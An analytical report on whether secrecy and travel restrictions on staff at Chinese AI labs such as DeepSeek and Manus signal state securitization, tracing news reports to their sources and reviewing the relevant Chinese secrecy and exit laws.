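# Secrecy and staff travel restrictions at frontier AI labs as signs of state securitization

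## What state securitization means and why secrecy is read as a sign of it

Since 2025 China has reportedly limited foreign travel by engineers, founders and executives at its private artificial intelligence companies. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources who said that government agencies had begun to require some of these people, at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. The United States has also tightened its control over frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The White House asks leading developers to submit new models for assessment before release, under a framework it will not publish. Outsiders see little of these companies' internal work, so analysts treat such controls as clues. Some conclude that the state now regards a lab as a security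 asset. Others even suspect that the lab's work is passing to the army or the intelligence services.

When a lab's engineers must ask permission to travel, the state may have done nothing more than make it harder for a foreign company to hire them. Or officials may now choose what the engineers build, or the engineers may be building it for the military. An outsider can't tell which from the travel rule alone.

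Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, the lab at the centre of the Chinese reports, in Hangzhou in May 2023, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports*. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. Its parent is High-Flyer, a hedge fund, and when the first travel reports appeared in 2025, DeepSeek had about 130 employees and High-Flyer about 200, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

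### The definition and its application to AI

Securitization here is the international relations term, not the financial one. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They kept the traditional idea that security concerns survival, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, but shifted attention from security problems themselves to how people construct an issue as a security problem. The issue can belong to any of five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal or political, so a chatbot company can be treated as a security issue just as a missile can.

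In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) describe a process in which a securitizing actor, often a government official, tells an audience that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", usually the nation. The actor then claims the right to extraordinary measures that ordinary politics would not allow, and the audience accepts or rejects the claim. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde treated the claim as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes their phrase "by saying the words, something is done".

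That emphasis on speech doesn't fit the Chinese travel limits well, because they reached the public through unnamed sources and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, following later work in the field, allow that securitization can also happen through practice, when a state simply handles an issue as a threat. This broader sense is the useful one for judging labs. It defines securitization as the process by which a state comes to treat something as a matter of national security that justifies exceptional controls.

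Under this definition, the danger does not have to be real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells state that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal of a threat has persuaded people. A government can securitize a lab whose models are mediocre, so tight control is weak evidence about how good the models are.

In their own study, which covers the United States, they coded twenty-five texts by government bodies, technical organizations and the press for terms such as "adversary" and "regulation", and found two ways of talking about AI as a security matter. Threat-based language names an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures, and the framework the two researchers adapt lists secrecy among those measures. Risk-based language describes diffuse future harms and leads to precaution and regulation. Two official documents illustrate the contrast. In a 2019 report by the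 National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, militarization accounted for 10.67% of all codings and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%.

A national security commission can be expected to write like that, and the counts measure how officials write, which may differ from what they do. Still, the distinction gives the theoretical reason for reading secrecy as a sign of securitization. Officials who see a named adversary will use secrecy as one of their tools, whereas a regulator worried about diffuse harm has less use for it. In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay on American policy, Leicht argues that states have repeatedly taken control of powerful technologies, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers, and he expects the same for frontier AI. He sees a constant direction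 in the recent moves, "information is controlled, power is consolidated", but grants that the individual steps are often innocuous decisions by labs or hurried ones by officials, and that many are partly reversed.

The weak point is the direction of the inference. Securitization tends to produce secrecy, but plenty of secrecy has other origins.

Chinese policy texts are easy to misread in translation because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which terms occur near each other in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was linked to more of the other terms than any other word was. Its closest neighbour was "stability", followed by "testing". A translated Chinese rule that mentions "security" may therefore concern chatbot content or routine evaluation, and the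 word alone does not show that anyone had national defence in mind.

### Protection, direction and military absorption

News reports about securitized labs tend to run together three relations between a state and a company.

Protection means that the state keeps outsiders from taking a lab's people, methods, or model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model), but does not change the lab's work. For example, The Information reported in early 2025 that the government of Zhejiang, High-Flyer's home province, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person, according to two people with knowledge of the situation.

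Under direction, the state influences what the lab does, such as which projects it takes on or which hardware it uses. According to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, President Trump has said that Beijing broadly refuses to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wants China to develop its own. Trump is not a neutral source, but if he is right, this is direction for an industrial purpose, and not necessarily a military one. How far Beijing directs its AI firms is disputed. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that the Communist Party asserts vertical control over companies and research institutes once it classes a technology as strategically vital. But he also describes local governments that pursued economic gains from AI at the expense of the central government's security aims, and he rejects the view of China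 as a single coordinated actor.

Military absorption, which is narrower than either, means that a lab's staff, compute or unreleased models are put to work on military or intelligence tasks. An army's use of models that anyone can download does not count. This exclusion matters a good deal for DeepSeek because it publishes its weights. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, points out that a government holding a model's weights can use the capability on its own terms, without depending on the company that made it. A Chinese or foreign army unit could run DeepSeek's published models without the company knowing, so evidence of such use does not indicate whether the lab works for the military.

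Protection can occur without the other two because a state has enough reason for it alone. The state loses something if a rival hires its best engineers or buys the company that employs them, whatever those engineers were working on. Protection is also easier to set up, since it requires only a list of names and an official to approve trips, while absorption requires military tasks that suit the lab and people on the army's side who can use the results.

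Serious protection of model weights may bring intelligence officers into a purely commercial lab. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) discusses the five security levels that the research organization RAND defined for guarding weights. At the time, no company met the third level, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insider threats. Belfield expects that companies may need advice and support from their own country's security agencies to reach the upper levels, which are meant to hold off hostile states. An observer who learned of such contacts could easily mistake them for the start of a weapons programme.

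Security treatment can also work against absorption by pushing a lab away from government work. In February 2026, as Grogan recounts, the US government formally designated Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. The company challenged the designation in court in March.

Signs that a state is protecting a lab are weaker evidence that it has absorbed the lab than they may seem. A state that gives a lab intelligence tasks will almost certainly want to protect it, so absorption should nearly always come with signs of protection, but a state may also protect a lab it has not absorbed.

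### The markers

A marker is an observable fact that analysts use as evidence about something they cannot observe. Four markers come up in the debate about AI labs.

Travel limits range from requiring staff to report trips, to requiring permission before each trip (exit approval), to ordering a named person not to leave the country (an exit ban). They also differ in who imposes them. The Information's three sources on DeepSeek said company executives had barred some research staff from traveling freely, while Bloomberg's sources in 2026 attributed limits to government agencies. Officials may have prompted a company's rule, but claiming so requires evidence.

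Publication restrictions govern which papers, code or weights a lab may release. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that days later an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the registration to release models openly and license them overseas. The account added that the controls would not cover foreign access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. If that is correct, the state has proposed export controls but already cleared DeepSeek to release models abroad. This fits protection or direction better than an attempt to reserve the released models for the army, though it leaves open what happens to models the company has not released.

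In a security review, officials examine a model, an investor or a deal before it can go ahead. Semafor's *View* reports that Washington asks developers for their most powerful models 30 days before release. The White House announced in August 2026 that the framework for these assessments was ready, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. The Semafor column suggests that there is little to hide yet because the science of evaluating models is so young. Secrecy about a review procedure therefore does not show that the procedure is extensive.

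Classification proposals would have a government formally designate AI research as secret, with legal penalties for disclosure. A proposal is mainly evidence of what its proponents want. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention a similar proposal from 2024, when a commission that advises the US Congress recommended pursuing artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The recommendation shows what the commissioners wanted, but it did not put any lab under government control.

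### Six explanations for the same secrecy

When a lab falls silent or its staff stop travelling, at least six explanations deserve a hearing.

1. Military absorption. The engineers know about military or intelligence work, and the state wants them and their results out of foreign reach.

2. Protection of technology and talent from foreign buyers. Bloomberg's sources called guarding against technology leaks a key policy goal. The limits came amid a dispute over Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore; Beijing demanded that Meta undo the deal and reportedly barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country while it investigated. The sources did not think the wider limits were necessarily connected. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the curbs were unsurprising when American companies offer pay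 in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

3. Political control of firms. Between 2020 and 2022 Chinese authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads these years as part of a cycle: Beijing loosens its grip when it feels technologically behind and reasserts control when it feels strong. On that view DeepSeek's success would by itself invite tighter control, with no military purpose. The Carnegie analysis is careful about prediction, though, since a weak economy now pulls the other way.

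4. Commercial secrecy. A company that has found a cheaper way to train models has every reason to keep its staff from talking to competitors. The Decoder noted in 2025 that nobody had confirmed whether DeepSeek's management or the government was behind the travel limits. NDTV passed on a claim from unnamed sources that the purpose was to stop disclosure of confidential data, which might include trade secrets or even state secrets. Those are very different things for an outsider to find in one sentence.

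5. Withholding for safety. A developer may hold a model back because it could do damage. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only a limited release in April 2026 over its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, as PJ Media's *The Government Claims That Anthropic's 'Mythos' Is a 'Generational Leap'* (2026) relates on the strength of reporting by Axios. By that second-hand account the government shared the worry, so in such cases safety and securitization can be hard to pull apart.

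6. Concealment of sanctioned chips or of a compute shortage. American rules bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. A lab that trained its models on smuggled ones would not want to describe its hardware in a paper, or to have a talkative engineer at a conference abroad. Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* points to analyses of DeepSeek's possible acquisition of illegally imported chips. A lab short of chips might also publish less because it has less to publish, and prefer not to say why. Export controls do not guarantee such a shortage: the Carnegie authors judge that those of October 2022 had only a modest effect, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied.

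These explanations can be true at the same time. A Chinese official might approve a travel list to stop poaching and also welcome the leverage over a rich founder, while the company is glad to keep its methods at home. Good evidence for another cause therefore does not rule out absorption, but it does mean we need not assume absorption to explain the secrecy.

### What makes a marker informative

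A car in a neighbour's drive is strong evidence that she is at home if she drives everywhere, because the car is gone when she is out. If she takes the train to work, the car is also there while she is away, so seeing it is almost no evidence that she is at home. The car is in the drive whenever she is at home in both cases, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often it is there when she is out, which people forget to check.

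A marker is informative only if it is more common when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio between those two frequencies, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the marker should change an observer's mind. The conclusion also depends on the base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant group before any particular evidence comes in. If the neighbour works on an oil rig and spends one week in eight at home, the base rate is one in eight, so an observer should begin by doubting that she is in, and a moderately strong sign will not overturn that doubt.

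How strongly travel limits count as evidence depends on the hypothesis. If a Chinese agency has required a private lab's engineers to get approval before leaving the country because it considers their work strategically important, that is already close to the definition of securitization. The open questions are whether the agency really imposed the requirement and whether such control is exceptional. Bloomberg's report suggests that it is exceptional for private firms. Travel limits are much weaker evidence of military absorption. China has for years limited the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives at state firms, and most of the explanations above would lead to travel limits even at a lab that has never worked for the army. A marker that could support the stronger claim of military absorption would have to be rare at such labs, for example a documented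 transfer of unreleased models to a military institute.

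## What has been reported about travel limits on Chinese AI staff

Almost everything outsiders know about the Chinese travel limits comes from five reports that four newsrooms published between February 2025 and September 2026. All five rely on anonymous sources. The measures they describe range from advice about one destination to an order not to leave China, so anyone using travel limits as a sign of state securitization has to establish which measure a report supports and who imposed it.

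### From advice to exit ban

The mildest measure is official advice not to visit a country. The person can still go, though ignoring the advice may have consequences. Requiring staff to report trips also leaves the choice to them, but it tells the authorities who is going where, and perhaps whom they met. Requiring approval to leave the country takes that choice away. How harsh this is depends on how often requests are refused, and none of the coverage gives a refusal rate.

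Passport custody means that an employer or an authority keeps a traveller's passport. In practice it works much like exit approval, because the traveller has to ask for the passport back, but a private company can do it without the state's help. Only a state can enforce an exit ban at the border. A journalist who writes "ban" when a company took some passports therefore misstates both who imposed the restriction and what it was.

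### Advice to founders and passports at DeepSeek, 2025

The earliest of the five reports appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 28 February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. The newspaper's sources said Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. Timsina (2025) summarised the report for Reuters in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. According to that summary, officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that executives might be detained as bargaining chips in talks between Washington and Beijing. The precedent for such a detention is Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018 at American request. A government worried about detention would warn any prominent executive, whether or not the company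 had secrets to protect.

Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang issued warnings but no official ban, as GZERO Media (2025) pointed out. The Decoder reported that the advice also covered American allies, which executives were told to visit only when necessary. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that people had to report their contacts in detail after returning. The Journal's report is thus evidence of travel advice and some trip reporting, but not of a requirement to get approval before leaving the country. The Chinese government's information office did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Taipei Times (2025), which printed the Reuters text.

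On 14 March 2025, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu of The Information reported that DeepSeek's executives had forbidden some employees who research and develop models from travelling abroad freely, citing three people familiar with the company. The article mentions the provincial government only in connection with the screening of investors.

The free opening of their article covers the travel limit but not the passports, which are mentioned by outlets that summarised the rest. The Verge reported in *Deepseek engineers have handed in their china passports* that the company has taken the passports of "some key employees". NDTV reported that the parent company, High-Flyer, holds them and that the employees need approval to leave. The DeepSeek report therefore supports the claim that a private company is holding staff passports, which in effect lets the employer veto trips. As far as the coverage shows,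 none of the three people said that officials had asked for this.

### Exit bans and exit approval, 2026

The next report came a year later, in March 2026, when the Financial Times wrote that Chinese authorities had barred two Manus co-founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief researcher Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. Bloomberg's summary, published on 25 March as Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), credits three people with knowledge of the matter. The two men normally work from Singapore. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned them to a meeting in Beijing and questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules. They then learned that they could not leave. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, a longer version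 of Bloomberg's text, says neither man had been charged. Meta replied that its purchase of Manus had complied fully with the law.

This is the only exit ban among the five reports, and its purpose is the clearest of the measures because of how it seems to have ended. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) cites an August Financial Times report that Beijing planned to lift the ban after the company had abandoned the sale to Meta. Xiao had told his staff that he would soon return to Singapore, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *Manus將恢復獨立營運 創辦人旅行禁令傳擬解禁*. The ban looks like leverage over the deal. The two founders knew as much in August as they had in March, so if the authorities had held them because of what they knew, undoing the sale would have been an odd reason to let them go.

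Bloomberg's report of 26 May 2026 is the most important of the five for judging AI labs because it attributes a standing requirement for exit approval to government agencies. According to Bloomberg's full text, carried by The Straits Times, officials choose people for the list by assessing how critical they are to the country, not by rank or employer alone. Some engineers at private firms had already been required to report their trips for some time, though not necessarily to get permission, which they now need.

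The selection of individuals by their importance to the country is the detail that best fits securitization. A company worried about poaching would also pick out its best people, but based on their value to the company. Bloomberg did not say how many sources it had, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not answer its questions.

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies now also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips, because the authorities considered the executives' work vital to national security. Two people said that agencies had already told several executives to clear their relatives' travel, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which translated long passages of the report. The sources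 did not know whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the list. According to the Hong Kong financial site etnet's *【ＡＩ】彭博：中國升級頂尖AI人才海外出行限制，配偶子女也受限* (2026), they expected the list to grow, and the industry ministry again did not answer a faxed request.

Bloomberg did not explain why the state would restrict relatives, but HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*, a reprint from the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, offers a plausible reason, drawn from a Reuters report about Microsoft. In 2024 Microsoft invited 1,000 of its top engineers in China to transfer to the United States or three other Western countries. Only about a third accepted, and many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and companies, where they could continue advanced research and stay near their families. If family ties keep engineers in China, a state that fears emigration has a reason to control the family's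 travel too. Because the motive is to retain talent, it would apply equally to engineers who build consumer products such as shopping assistants.

In the same article, Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations called this the first extension to families that he knew of. That seems too strong, because Bloomberg, as relayed in OBOZ.UA's *У Китаї ввели обмеження з виїзду за кордон для ШІ-фахівців*, describes older limits on nuclear scientists, university researchers and state executives that also covered their families. On that account, the state extended an existing practice to private companies in 2026.

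A sixth account comes from one executive at a well-known mainland maker of AI chips. He told Sing Tao Daily's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026) that his company's secret-related personnel, the legal category for people whose posts give them access to state secrets, had faced exit limits for several years. He is one of them and needs strict approval even to visit Hong Kong, but his wife and children can still travel, and his children can apply to study abroad. His account suggests that some AI hardware staff needed approval before the recent reports, and it fits Bloomberg's caution about families. However, he is the only such person in the article, and his description of his family's situation contradicts its headline, which states that families of secret-related personnel need approval to leave.

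No newsroom seems to have reported a further travel measure between then and the start of December 2026. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, published late in the year, describes the Manus founders as having been "temporarily barred". It also describes Chinese entrepreneurs who are still moving to Singapore, but more discreetly, so the limits evidently leave at least some founders free to go.

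The table sets the five original reports side by side, with the details that their relays preserve.

| Report and sources | Actor | Measure | People covered | Stated reason | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, 28 February 2025; unnamed people, no number given | Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang | Advice to avoid the United States; reporting of contacts after trips | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers | Leaks; detention of executives as bargaining chips | Information office did not immediately respond |
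| The Information, 14 March 2025; three people | Company executives | Limits on travel abroad; passport custody by High-Flyer | Some research and development staff at DeepSeek | Leaks of trade secrets, or even state secrets | No known confirmation |
| Financial Times, March 2026; three people | Chinese authorities, after a meeting with the planning agency | Exit ban | Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao of Manus | Possible breach of foreign investment rules | Commerce ministry had announced a review of the deal; no known confirmation of the ban |
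| Bloomberg, 26 May 2026; unnamed people, no number given | Unnamed government agencies | Exit approval | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek | Guarding against technology leaks | Industry ministry did not respond |
| Bloomberg, 28 September 2026; two people on the notices to families | Unnamed government agencies | Exit approval for relatives | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Keeping technology and information from the United States | Industry ministry did not respond |

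The official silence is weak evidence either way. A ministry would not tell a foreign reporter that it had drawn up a confidential list, but it might also ignore a fax about a list it had nothing to do with.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

Dozens of articles in several languages repeat the DeepSeek passport story, which can easily make it seem well confirmed. A reader can find out how many sources the story has by following each article's attribution back to the outlet it credits, and repeating this until they reach a journalist who cites people or documents.

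Novyny.LIVE's *DeepSeek developers now under travel restrictions from China* credits the Indian outlet Firstpost. Firstpost credits The Information and quotes almost all of The Verge's item, which also credits The Information. Osawa and Liu's report in The Information cites three people. The claim published by these four outlets therefore comes from a single report.

Counting the outlets separately can greatly inflate the evidence. Suppose a report like this is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so four of them would give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. But the later outlets only passed the claim on, so all four articles would probably exist even if the three people were mistaken, and the combined ratio is close to 3.

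Some repetition is easy to spot, as with Timsina's Reuters article, which appears on Radio New Zealand's site and, nearly word for word, in the Taipei Times. Repetition is harder to notice when an original report mentions earlier stories. Bloomberg's May 2026 article mentions the Journal's story and the Manus exit bans, but it attributes the first to the Journal and the second to the Financial Times, so it confirms neither. Bloomberg's two reports are also not fully independent of each other, since the same newsroom may have used the same sources for both.

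An article can also combine repeated and original reporting. Most of Sing Tao's piece repeats Bloomberg, but the chip executive is the newspaper's own source and counts as separate evidence. Expert comment usually doesn't count as separate evidence. Toby Walsh told Information Age that trips home to China might now be "one way journeys", but he was reacting to Bloomberg's report and offered no separate knowledge of the list.

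Secondhand reports are still useful when the original is behind a paywall. If several reports in different languages contain the same specific detail, it probably comes from the original. Both Ukrainian summaries, for example, mention the two people who spoke about notices to families. A detail found in only one report deserves more suspicion, especially if it makes the story bigger.

### How the DeepSeek story changed

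Osawa and Liu wrote about "some" employees. The Verge kept the word in its text but dropped it from its headline. The Decoder left it out, writing that "Deepseek employees working on AI models must surrender their passports". Since the lab has about 130 people and its business is building models, a reader could take that to mean nearly everyone. Firstpost also described a stricter measure, saying that employees were "prohibited" from travelling outside China, where the original said they could not travel "freely".

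The reports also differ on who imposed the limits, which matters more for the question of securitization. The Decoder left this open. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* attributes the limits to the authorities in its headline, and its text says High-Flyer was "compelled" to store the documents. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first says the Chinese government confiscated the passports, but a few lines later says High-Flyer took them. Novyny.LIVE wrote that China "bans DeepSeek developers from traveling".

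The original article described a company's travel limit alongside a provincial government's screening of investors, and the Journal had just reported official warnings about travel. A hurried editor could easily have merged these into one government crackdown. That account may be true, but the three people's testimony doesn't establish it. Bloomberg's later report doesn't either, because it concerns a requirement that agencies began to impose in 2026.

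Firstpost also turned a figure of speech into an official act. The journalists Osawa and Liu had made their own comparison, writing that DeepSeek's fame had earned it "a status akin to national treasure". Firstpost wrote that Xi Jinping's administration had "labelled" the company a national treasure. Such a declaration by the country's leadership would be significant evidence of securitization.

Other outlets also changed details of Bloomberg's reports. Bloomberg described a requirement for selected individuals, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* applied it to "people working in AI at private firms". Information Age wrote "numerous individuals", although Bloomberg's sources gave no indication of how many. In September, the Slovenian magazine Monitor published *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* ("Top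 AI experts may not travel abroad"), but the article's text explained that they need permission.

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* departed furthest from Bloomberg's report. It says researchers surrender their passports to their employers, calls this "an exit ban applied informally and without judicial review", and says it affects several thousand people. It also dates the DeepSeek case to March 2026 instead of March 2025. The Bloomberg text carried by The Straits Times mentions passports only to say that state-owned enterprises hold those of senior executives and party officials, which may be where the confusion began. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* was more accurate, noting that the restrictions apply to people officials consider strategically important and that nobody knows how far the measure extends.

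### What no report establishes

Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know how many people the limits cover. The original passport story could involve at most roughly 130 people, the size of DeepSeek's staff, but the list Bloomberg describes could contain a few dozen names or many hundreds. A short list of founders and chief scientists would suggest that the state wants to keep a few irreplaceable people and their companies in China, while a long list that included junior engineers would suggest that it is trying to protect specific technical knowledge.

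The agency that issued the restrictions is also unknown. Reports name an agency only in the Manus case, and they establish that the planning commission questioned the founders, not that it issued the ban. Bloomberg wrote of "government agencies" and "relevant authorities". It sent its questions to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but that is not evidence that the ministry was responsible. The agency's identity matters because approval by an industry regulator would fit the protection of technology, whereas approval by a military body would be a reason to look much harder at what the engineers were doing. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes new exit rules, in effect since 15 September 2026, that provide for exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to the country's industries or technology.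 This is a different measure from requiring approval for everyone on a list, so the rules do not settle which agency is responsible.

None of the reports connects the limits to military work, and their anonymous sources described no military customer, task or transfer of staff. The sources attributed the limits to concerns about leaks, the loss of technology to American companies and the possible detention of executives, and to foreign investment rules. The closest any source came to a military link was the September phrase about work vital to national security, which covered executives at chip companies as well as AI developers. China has reason to regard chip-making as vital while American export controls restrict its chip supply, whoever uses the chips.

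## Which rules allow the travel limits and who else is subject to them

No report names the legal basis for the travel limits on AI staff. But Chinese law provides only a few ways to stop an engineer from leaving the country, and they differ in what they imply about her work. The State Secrets Law requires people with access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad. The Exit and Entry Administration Law lets ministries ban individuals from leaving. Two State Council regulations from the summer of 2026 add rules about controlled technology.

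### Staff with access to state secrets

China's legislature revised the Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024, and the revision took effect on 1 May. The law sorts secret-related personnel into three tiers (core, important and general), depending on how far their posts involve state secrets. Employers must vet these staff, who also sign a secrecy undertaking. Under Article 45, the staff need approval from "relevant departments" before leaving the country. The authorities must refuse if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests.

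The limits continue after the employee leaves the post. Under Article 46, she must return any secret material and enter a cooling-off period, during which she may not take a new job or go abroad in breach of the secrecy rules. The law does not set the length of this period. A former employee who can't travel may therefore still be under a restriction from her old post, regardless of what her lab is doing now.

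The requirement that secret-related staff get approval before leaving the country predates the AI boom. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) compares the 2010 and 2024 versions of the law and shows that the 2010 version already included it. If private AI engineers have recently become subject to the requirement, the change is in who counts as secret-related.

Article 13 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), in Lexis China's translation, lists seven kinds of state secret. They include secrets of economic and social development and of science and technology, as well as national defence. The Central Military Commission defines the scope of military secrets, and the civilian secrecy administration, alone or with the ministries concerned, defines the rest.

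A private lab could acquire such secrets without any contact with the army. If a ministry hired it to build a search tool for confidential economic files, Article 42 would require the ministry to sign a secrecy agreement with the company, and under Article 18 the company would take over the secrecy level of the material it handled. The engineers on the project could then need approval to visit Hong Kong. Evidence that a lab's engineers were secret-related personnel would show that they have access to something the state has classified, which a travel limit alone does not establish, but it would not show that the secret is military.

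Article 41 of the same law requires a company to pass an official review and obtain a secrecy qualification before it does secret work in weapons research and production or builds secret military facilities. A weapons qualification at an AI lab would be better evidence, because it would be hard to explain unless the lab did military work. Other qualifications cover work that may be entirely civilian, such as integrating secret computer systems.

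Cautious managers may also list too many posts as secret-related, because they would be blamed for a leak but not for an employee missing a conference. The implementing regulations revised by China's State Council (2024) give the head of each organisation overall responsibility for its secrecy work, and the law provides for disciplinary action against those directly responsible for a major leak.

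### Exit bans and the September 2026 regulation

Under China's Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, officials can stop named people at the border. Article 12 covers criminal suspects and some people with unresolved civil cases, among others (English text at China Daily, *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China*). Article 12(5), the clause that matters for AI staff, lets departments of the State Council bar a citizen from leaving if the departure may endanger national security or interests, according to *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), written for clients of the Chinese law firm Han Kun.

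The clause requires neither an offence nor access to secrets. A ban under it would show that a central department had treated one person's departure as a security matter, which is close to the definition of securitization. But the ban would reveal little about the person's work, since the clause could cover a weapons scientist or a founder whose company Beijing does not want to lose.

The State Council's exit and entry regulation, Order 841, has been in force since 15 September 2026, and press accounts of its Article 4 contradict one another. The advocacy group Human Rights in China, in a weekly brief by HRIC (2026), treated it as a rule about what citizens do abroad, with bans of six months to three years. Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, wrote that the restrictions "specifically target" people who work in batteries, rare earths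 and artificial intelligence. The bilingual text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) allows a check. Article 4 provides for bans in three situations:

- A citizen has served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or for crossing the border illegally. Immigration authorities may bar the person for six months to three years after the penalty.
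- A citizen has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province, may impose a ban of six months to three years from the date of return.
- A citizen has violated export-control, technology-trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry or another State Council department may impose a ban, and the article sets no maximum length.

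HRIC accurately described the paragraph on conduct abroad but left out the one on technology, which is more relevant to an AI engineer. The official English summary, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), also left it out, mentioning only that the regulation "refines restrictive measures". Prior was referring to the technology paragraph, but Article 4 names no industry. Both he and The New Indian Express left out the requirement that the person has broken a rule.

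Specialists have made the same mistake. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, translated the paragraph correctly, but its commentary describes a basis for bans that goes beyond breaches of particular rules. Tsai Wen-hsuan (2026), a political scientist at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, put an "or" between the violation and the danger, which makes each a separate ground for a ban. The text supports Song and Guan's stricter reading. The authorities need a violation that may also endanger security, and they may not bar someone under this paragraph merely because of her occupation or employer.

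This may not protect an engineer much, because a ministry decides whether she has violated the rules, without a court. Under Article 6 the authorities must tell her in writing the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and how to appeal, but they may withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A violation may be easy to find, since Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether even a conversation or remote access to a system could count as a transfer of controlled technology. Even without a violation, the authorities can still use clause 12(5). Tsai worries that China could use vague phrases about national security against people with technical expertise. He bases this on Article 10 of the new regulation, but Song and Guan describe that article as a set of duties for visa and emigration agents, so the older clause 12(5) supports his worry better.

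A ban based on the technology paragraph would suggest that a ministry suspected an illegal technology transfer. If anything, that would be slight evidence against military absorption, because the authorities could already use the State Secrets Law to control people who know military secrets.

### The outbound investment rules

Order 837, in force since 1 July 2026, governs investment abroad by companies, other organisations and individual residents. Its Article 13, in the translation titled Xinhua's *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*, forbids these investors to transfer technology whose export China prohibits by sending technical staff across the border, organising people to work abroad, or providing technical guidance or training. If China restricts a technology's export but does not prohibit it, investors need permission to transfer it in these ways. The technology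 export catalogue determines whether an AI lab's methods are prohibited or restricted.

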